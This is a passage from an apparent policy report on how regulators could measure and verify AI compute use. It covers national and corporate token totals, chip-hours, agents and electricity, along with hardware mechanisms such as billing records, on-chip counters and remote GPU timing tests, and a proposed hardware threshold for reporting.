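Google's parent company, Alphabet, also publishes a narrower figure every quarter. Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) describes it as the tokens that Google's own models process "via direct API use by our customers", meaning through other companies' software. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this figure rose from 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025 to nearly 32 billion a year later. In May 2026 it was about 19 billion, a quarter of Google's total.

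China publishes national totals for daily token use. Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, said that it rose from just over 1 trillion tokens at the start of 2025 to 100 trillion at the end of the year and 140 trillion in March 2026, according to an article from the Fujian provincial government (2026). TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) reports more than 500 trillion for June and explains that the figure measures total processing, not the number of users or models.

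Converting everything to tokens per second makes the totals easier to compare. The last row is an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View, which Epoch AI cited in May 2026:

| Total | Date | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Google, all services | May 2026 | 1.2 billion |
| Google, customers' API use | Third quarter of 2026 | 530 million |
| China | March 2026 | 1.6 billion |
| China | June 2026 | 5.8 billion |
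| World | Spring 2026 | 5 billion |

China's total for June is higher than the estimate for the whole world a few weeks earlier. Use may have grown very quickly, but the two figures probably also count different things. China's total rose 40% between December and March, then 3.6-fold by June. TechNode links the growth to wider adoption and to agents, but doesn't say whether the count also came to cover more companies. A legal reporting duty would need to define what is counted in the same way for every report.

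### Which tokens to count

Epoch AI thinks Google's total very likely includes both input and output tokens. If an average request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, Google's models generate about 130 million output tokens per second. If requests looked like those of the coding agents in SemiAnalysis's AgentX test, with about 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens, the figure would be less than 4 million. Companies should therefore report input and output tokens separately. They should also list cached input separately, since it takes much less arithmetic to process.

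Tokens also take different amounts of computation depending on the model. In Epoch AI's formula, a model performs about two operations per token for each weight it uses, before counting attention. Llama 3.1 405B therefore needs about 810 billion operations per token and Llama 3 8B about 16 billion, a 50-fold difference. Epoch AI doesn't know the average size of the models behind the published token totals, so it can't tell how much hardware those tokens required.

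Weighting each token by the operations needed to produce it would account for the load on the chips but not for the model's capabilities. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token, so each of its tokens would count for about an eighth of a token from Llama 3.1 405B, although V4-Pro is more capable. Requiring a separate token total for each model would be simpler.

A rule also has to specify whether internal use counts. Epoch AI reports that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 23 million per second. If a company runs its own models for its staff, a requirement to report only sales to customers would leave that use out.

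### Use and spare capacity

A token total shows how much a company served, which may be much less than it could have served. Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026) cites an industry ministry figure of 71.4% for the utilisation rate of China's computing facilities. If the rest of their capacity was idle, they could have done 40% more work.

A chip can be busy all day and still produce far less than it could. In the MLCommons results, Nvidia's Vera Rubin system produced 61 times as many tokens with a large batch as with a small one, but a record of busy hours would look the same in both cases.

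Records of use also can't show how much capacity better software would add. 第一财经's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026) describes Mooncake, a Chinese serving system that uses separate groups of chips to read prompts and write answers. It reportedly allows the same hardware to accept 75% more requests. An operator's token total would reflect that gain only after the operator installed the system and customers used the extra capacity.

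### Chip-hours, agents and energy

Chip-hours account for time, unlike the US limit on rented computing power. Renting 750 H100s for a day comes to 18,000 chip-hours, and for a year, about 6.6 million. However, an hour on an H100 isn't equivalent to an hour on a GB300, so a provider would have to list the hours for each type of chip separately.

Counting agents requires more definitions. An agent that is waiting for a program to finish writes no tokens, and some agents start others to do part of a task. A rule would have to specify whether waiting and subordinate agents count, and how long an agent must run before it counts. The company serving the model may not know how many agents it is serving, because the program directing an agent can run on the customer's computer. The company then receives a series of requests and has to work out which ones belong to the same agent.

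Energy use is easy to measure but hard to translate into an amount of AI served. National Business Daily reported in September 2026 that China's internet data services had used more than 60 billion kilowatt-hours so far that year, over 40% more than in the same period of 2025. Daily token use had grown about 1,000-fold in two years. The electricity figure also covers services unrelated to language models, and efficiency gains can raise the number of tokens per kilowatt-hour, so electricity use and token use need not rise together.

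### How a regulator could check the records

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring AI hardware or enforcing limits on it. "Currently deployable" means that a working prototype or product exists. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research, while those that "require R&D" are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Ansari calls the least developed ideas "speculative". These are the ratings for the mechanisms most relevant to checking use:

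| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud providers' billing and technical records | Currently deployable |
| Software that recognises AI training from a cluster's activity | Currently deployable with cooperative providers; near-term otherwise |
| Customer identity checks, with tracking of chip-hours | Near-term |
| Power monitoring | Currently deployable as a rough measure; near-term for identifying AI |
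| On-chip meters that count operations | Requires R&D |
| Checks on chip location | Near-term in software; requires R&D for tamper-resistant hardware |
| Chip registry | Near-term |
| Secure hardware that certifies what a chip ran | Requires R&D |
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable |

Researchers designed most of these mechanisms to monitor training. Ansari finds that nobody has yet produced a comprehensive framework for governing the computing power used to run models.

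Cloud billing records are the easiest place to start. Providers already record the type of chips a customer uses, the chip-hours, how the chips are connected, and their power and network use. An inspector could compare these records with the customer's own report. But billing records don't cover companies that own their chips, and no provider can total what a customer rents across several providers.

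Power monitoring can confirm that a site is active, but many kinds of scientific and financial computing also use a lot of electricity. Ansari found no published study of how often power data would lead an inspector to mistake other work for AI training.

### Counters and meters on the chip

According to a RAND report that Ansari cites, the H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses, power and traffic to other chips. One counter alone is a poor measure of how many tokens a chip produces. For example, when eight H100s run Llama 3.1 70B with their memory full, they read from memory at close to the maximum rate whether they serve long sessions or short chats, but they produce about 65 times as many tokens per second with short chats.

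The operations counter would help tell these cases apart, since the arithmetic units would be busy about a third of the time for the chats and less than 5% of the time for the long sessions. An inspector who also knew the model and the typical length of a conversation could estimate the number of tokens. Without that information, the inspector could tell from the counters how heavily a chip is being used, but not how many people or agents it serves.

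Nvidia built these counters to find software faults, not to provide evidence to regulators, so Ansari considers them suitable mainly for domestic rules where companies cooperate. For treaties, Ansari favours a separate processor in a sealed enclosure that would monitor the AI chip's instructions and data. Another design would spread thousands of small security circuits across the chip. Ten thousand would take up less than 1% of an H100's area.

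Neither design is ready. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to enter use. Even then, if a meter counts operations, the regulator would still have to convert them into tokens or agents.

### Testing a chip remotely

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, looked for ways to detect heavy use without relying on the chip's counters or its host computer. A tester sends the chip a task over the network and times the answer. If another program is using the part of the chip that the task needs, the answer takes longer.

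They tried four kinds of task. Two of them involve hashing, which turns data into a short code that nobody can predict without doing the calculation:

| Method | Task | Chip tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of work | Search for a number whose hash meets a target | T4, an older Nvidia chip | Times varied widely, but rose when a larger model ran alongside |
| Verifiable delay function | Long chains of calculations that must run in order | T4 | Times were steadier, and changed when models competed for the same arithmetic units |
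| Matrix multiplication | Multiply matrices with 32,768 rows and columns | H100 | Larger models caused longer delays |
| Memory residency | Hash a large block of data stored in advance | H100 | Answers were over 350 milliseconds slower when the data was outside high-bandwidth memory |

The memory test filled 60 GB of the H100's memory with random data, which can't be compressed. At random moments, the tester sent new numbers that the chip had to combine with the stored data and hash. When a Qwen model with 72 billion weights ran on the same chip, part of the test data no longer fit in high-bandwidth memory, and the chip took visibly longer to return the hash.

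A fast answer to the memory test therefore indicates that the test data still filled most of the memory at that moment, leaving little room for a large model. The test could help check chips that an owner has declared idle, but it doesn't measure how many tokens a working chip serves. In ten-minute trials on chips running language models, the memory test had almost no effect on power use or output, while the proof-of-work and delay tests noticeably reduced output. But the memory test leaves only about 20 GB of an 80 GB H100 free, so an owner couldn't serve large models normally while it was in place.

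Monfared and colleagues don't report how often their methods would raise a false alarm or miss a chip in use. Regulators would need those error rates before they could rely on the methods.

### Secrecy, privacy, cost and trust

Companies may object that detailed reports would expose trade secrets. Token totals for each model would show competitors which products are growing, and tokens per chip-hour would show how efficient a company's software is. A regulator could keep the detailed figures confidential and publish only national totals. Google has published its own total, which suggests that broad figures are not very sensitive.

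Secure hardware could eventually let a company prove a statement about its work without revealing the model. But researchers Ansari cites say detailed checks still require someone to look at the customer's code or data. Ansari also reports that the H100's secure mode doesn't support work spread across several chips, which rules out most large models.

Users' main concern is that a government might learn what they do with AI, but totals don't need to include any prompts or answers. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which cloud providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the customer approached a threshold, without examining any data or code. The provider would still have to know who the customer was, and European privacy law could complicate sharing such records with the United States. Ansari concludes that perfect privacy and perfect verification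 are incompatible, so a rule has to trade some of one for more of the other.

Basic reporting should not cost much, since cloud providers already track chip-hours and companies that charge by the token already count tokens. Counting agents or adding meters to chips would cost more.

It is harder to know whether the reported figures can be trusted. Ansari points out that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on companies' own figures for training compute, with no independent technical way to verify them. The best available check is to compare records from different sources, such as the company's token total, the cloud provider's chip-hours and the data centre's electricity bill.

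Such comparisons can catch large errors but not small ones. At rated speed, 94 H100 servers running Llama 3.1 70B could generate about 4.5 billion tokens a day in full-length sessions, or 290 billion in short chats. A report of 4 billion could therefore mean that the servers were almost fully used or almost idle. If the electricity bill showed heavy use all day, the inspector could ask for evidence that the sessions were long.

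### Using a chip count to decide who must report

Inspectors can count the chips in a building during an occasional visit and check them against a registry, without seeing any models or customer records. The count remains correct until someone moves the hardware. Visits take a lot of labour, but Ansari considers them feasible now. A regulator enforcing a limit on tokens or agents would need continuous access to a company's systems, because use can change within minutes. Countries would probably be less willing to accept continuous access in a treaty than periodic counts.

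A limit on use would also be awkward for the company. It knows before buying a chip whether it would exceed a hardware limit, but it can't know how many tokens its customers will want tomorrow. If demand rose suddenly, it might have to turn customers away.

A rule can avoid these problems by using a hardware threshold to decide who must report, then requiring those owners to report use. For example, it could require owners above a certain aggregate TPP or total memory to file a monthly report of input and output tokens for each model, chip-hours for each type of chip, the peak number of agents, and electricity use. The threshold would cover idle chips, which records of use miss, and the reports would reveal efficiency gains that don't show up in a chip count.

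The United States has used a similar arrangement. An executive order of October 2023 set reporting requirements for cloud providers whose clusters had fast enough network connections and could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, about as many as 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit speed. The government revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari takes the order as evidence that such reporting is administratively feasible, but says its accuracy remains untested when companies have reason to misreport.

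Reports would also help the regulator update the hardware threshold. If a company's output per H100-hour rose from one million tokens to three million in a year, with models of similar quality and similar requests, the regulator would know that the company's serving efficiency had tripled. That measurement would include gains from private software, which a laboratory test with public software would miss. An error in a report would also do less harm than an error in enforcing a cap, since the regulator could ask for a correction before restricting anyone's service.

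The threshold for reporting can't be too low, or universities and small companies would have to file detailed reports about a few machines. But a high threshold would miss small clusters, which can still run capable models. A treaty could therefore set a low threshold for registering chips, such as the 16 H100-equivalents that Scher and colleagues propose, and a higher one for monthly reports of use.
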